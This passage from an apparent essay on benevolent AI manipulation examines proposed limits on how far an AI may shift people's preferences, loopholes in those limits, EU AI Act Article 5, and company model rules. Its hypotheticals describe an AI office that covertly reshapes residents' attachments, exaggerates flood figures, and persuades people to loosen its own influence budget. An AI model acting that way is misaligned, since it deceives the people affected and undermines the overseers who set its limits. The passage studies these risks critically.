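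Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, set out limits on how far an AI system may change people. They describe preferences as having four layers, which are immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. All of these change over time, partly through contact with technology, so they do not try to stop AI systems from influencing people. Instead, the system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being under five restrictions:

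- *Inner coherence.* It may not create too much conflict between the layers, for example by feeding a craving that undermines a commitment.
- *Reflective endorsement.* The person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences may not move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The factual beliefs behind her preferences may not, on average, become less accurate.
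- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

Epistemic integrity would forbid the exaggerated flood figures, but not ten years of films and festivals that made residents fonder of the hills without telling them anything false. Reflective endorsement would not forbid the films and festivals either, because the residents would approve by the end, so preventing this kind of influence depends mostly on the bounded influence constraint.

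Kanwal and Tran define it partly by adding up, over all the steps, the gap between a person's expected preferences with and without the system's influence. The total may not exceed a budget *B*. Suppose residents score their love of the harbour out of 10, and those scores would stay constant if the office did nothing. If the office lowers each score by *r* points a year for ten years, the yearly gaps run from *r* to 10*r* and add up to 55*r*. With a budget of 5.5, the office can lower a score by 0.1 a year, or 1 point in all. With a budget of 55, it can lower a score by 1 a year, which would leave people who once loved the harbour with no attachment to it.

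Kanwal and Tran call their restrictions *meta-preferences*, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues' work on people's preferences about their own preferences. But in Kanwal and Tran's model, designers choose the restrictions, including the budget, and nothing requires them to ask the people concerned. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that other restrictions are possible and that each figure involves a moral judgement. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their proposal is a sketch that they have not tested.

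The formula also has a gap, because it compares expected preferences, which are averages over possible outcomes. A system that was equally likely to make Ann love the harbour much more or much less would leave her expected preference unchanged and use none of its budget. If the office applied the formula to the average resident, it could make half the town fanatical about the harbour and the other half about the hills. Designers could avoid this by comparing the full range of outcomes.

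Small influences need limits too. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, AI systems that could affect people's values changed them drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Mitelut and colleagues suggest building in fixed limits on how much a system may affect values, separate from what it maximises. Kanwal and Tran's total budget suits this danger better than a limit on each step, because many tiny changes can each stay within a per-step limit and still add up to a large one.

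None of these limits helps if the agent can influence the people who set them. An office with ten years and control of the schools could persuade residents to grant it a larger budget, and their agreement would be sincere. Making consent irrevocable prevents this, but it also binds people to a mistake and children to an agreement they never made. If people can withdraw their consent, the agent has a reason to influence whether they do.

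Ulysses stopped his crew's ears with wax so that they would keep following his instructions when the Sirens sang. The nearest equivalent for a society would be a body that the agent does not inform, pay or appoint, and that can stop the agent without the agent's cooperation. This body could compare a town the agent has influenced with a similar one it has left alone. Psychologists who want to deceive volunteers already work under a modest version of this arrangement. An ethics committee usually has to approve the study first, and the researchers have to tell the volunteers the truth afterwards.

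Telling people afterwards also gives an optimiser less reason to lie, because they are then certain to find out. However, the disclosure must come before the optimiser has had time to change how people will react to it. After thirty contented years in the hills, residents who learned how the office had moved them might just be grateful.

The remedies give different answers to the same three proposals:

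| Remedy | Exaggerate the flood figures | Lie to 10 people to stop others deceiving 100 | Spend ten years secretly making residents love the hills, without stating anything false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count autonomy in *W* | Allowed if the gain is large enough | Allowed | Allowed if the gain is large enough |
| Ban deception | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on whether hiding the purpose counts as deception |
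| Steer only in the open | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Agree limits in advance | Allowed only if residents accepted lies of this kind | Allowed only if the 10 accepted lies of this kind | Allowed within the agreed budget |

### Rules for today's AI systems

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

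Because of this last condition, the ban does not cover most benevolent manipulation. A system that tricked a smoker into quitting would impair her decision without causing her significant harm. The coastal town case is less clear, because the residents who lost the vote and had to leave could argue that they suffered significant harm even if the town as a whole was safer.

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised the draft of the article that the European Parliament had adopted that June. They objected mainly that the Act did not define its key terms precisely. They wanted it, for example, to define an informed decision as one in which the person understands the choice, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and knows how the AI is influencing her. They also proposed banning the manipulation of preferences, because the draft protected only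 behaviour. A system could change what someone wants now and affect what she does only much later, when nobody would connect the two. The final article still refers to behaviour, so it would be difficult to apply to a slow campaign to change a town's tastes.

AI companies have written broader rules for their own models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should treat it as a sign of manipulation if it would not want to disclose how it was influencing someone, or would expect that person to be upset on finding out. It should care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and should not tell even white lies.

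The same document contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, which have the form of Nozick's side constraints. They limit what Claude may do but do not require it to prevent others from doing the same things. Honesty is not on the list, though Anthropic says it should work almost as if it were.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. If a user plans something legal that endangers only himself, the model may express concern but should respect his decision. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine people's participation in civic life.

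Both documents therefore cover a well-meant lie that Article 5 would probably allow. But they describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is not evidence that the models do so. Either company can also change its rules without the consent of the people those rules protect.
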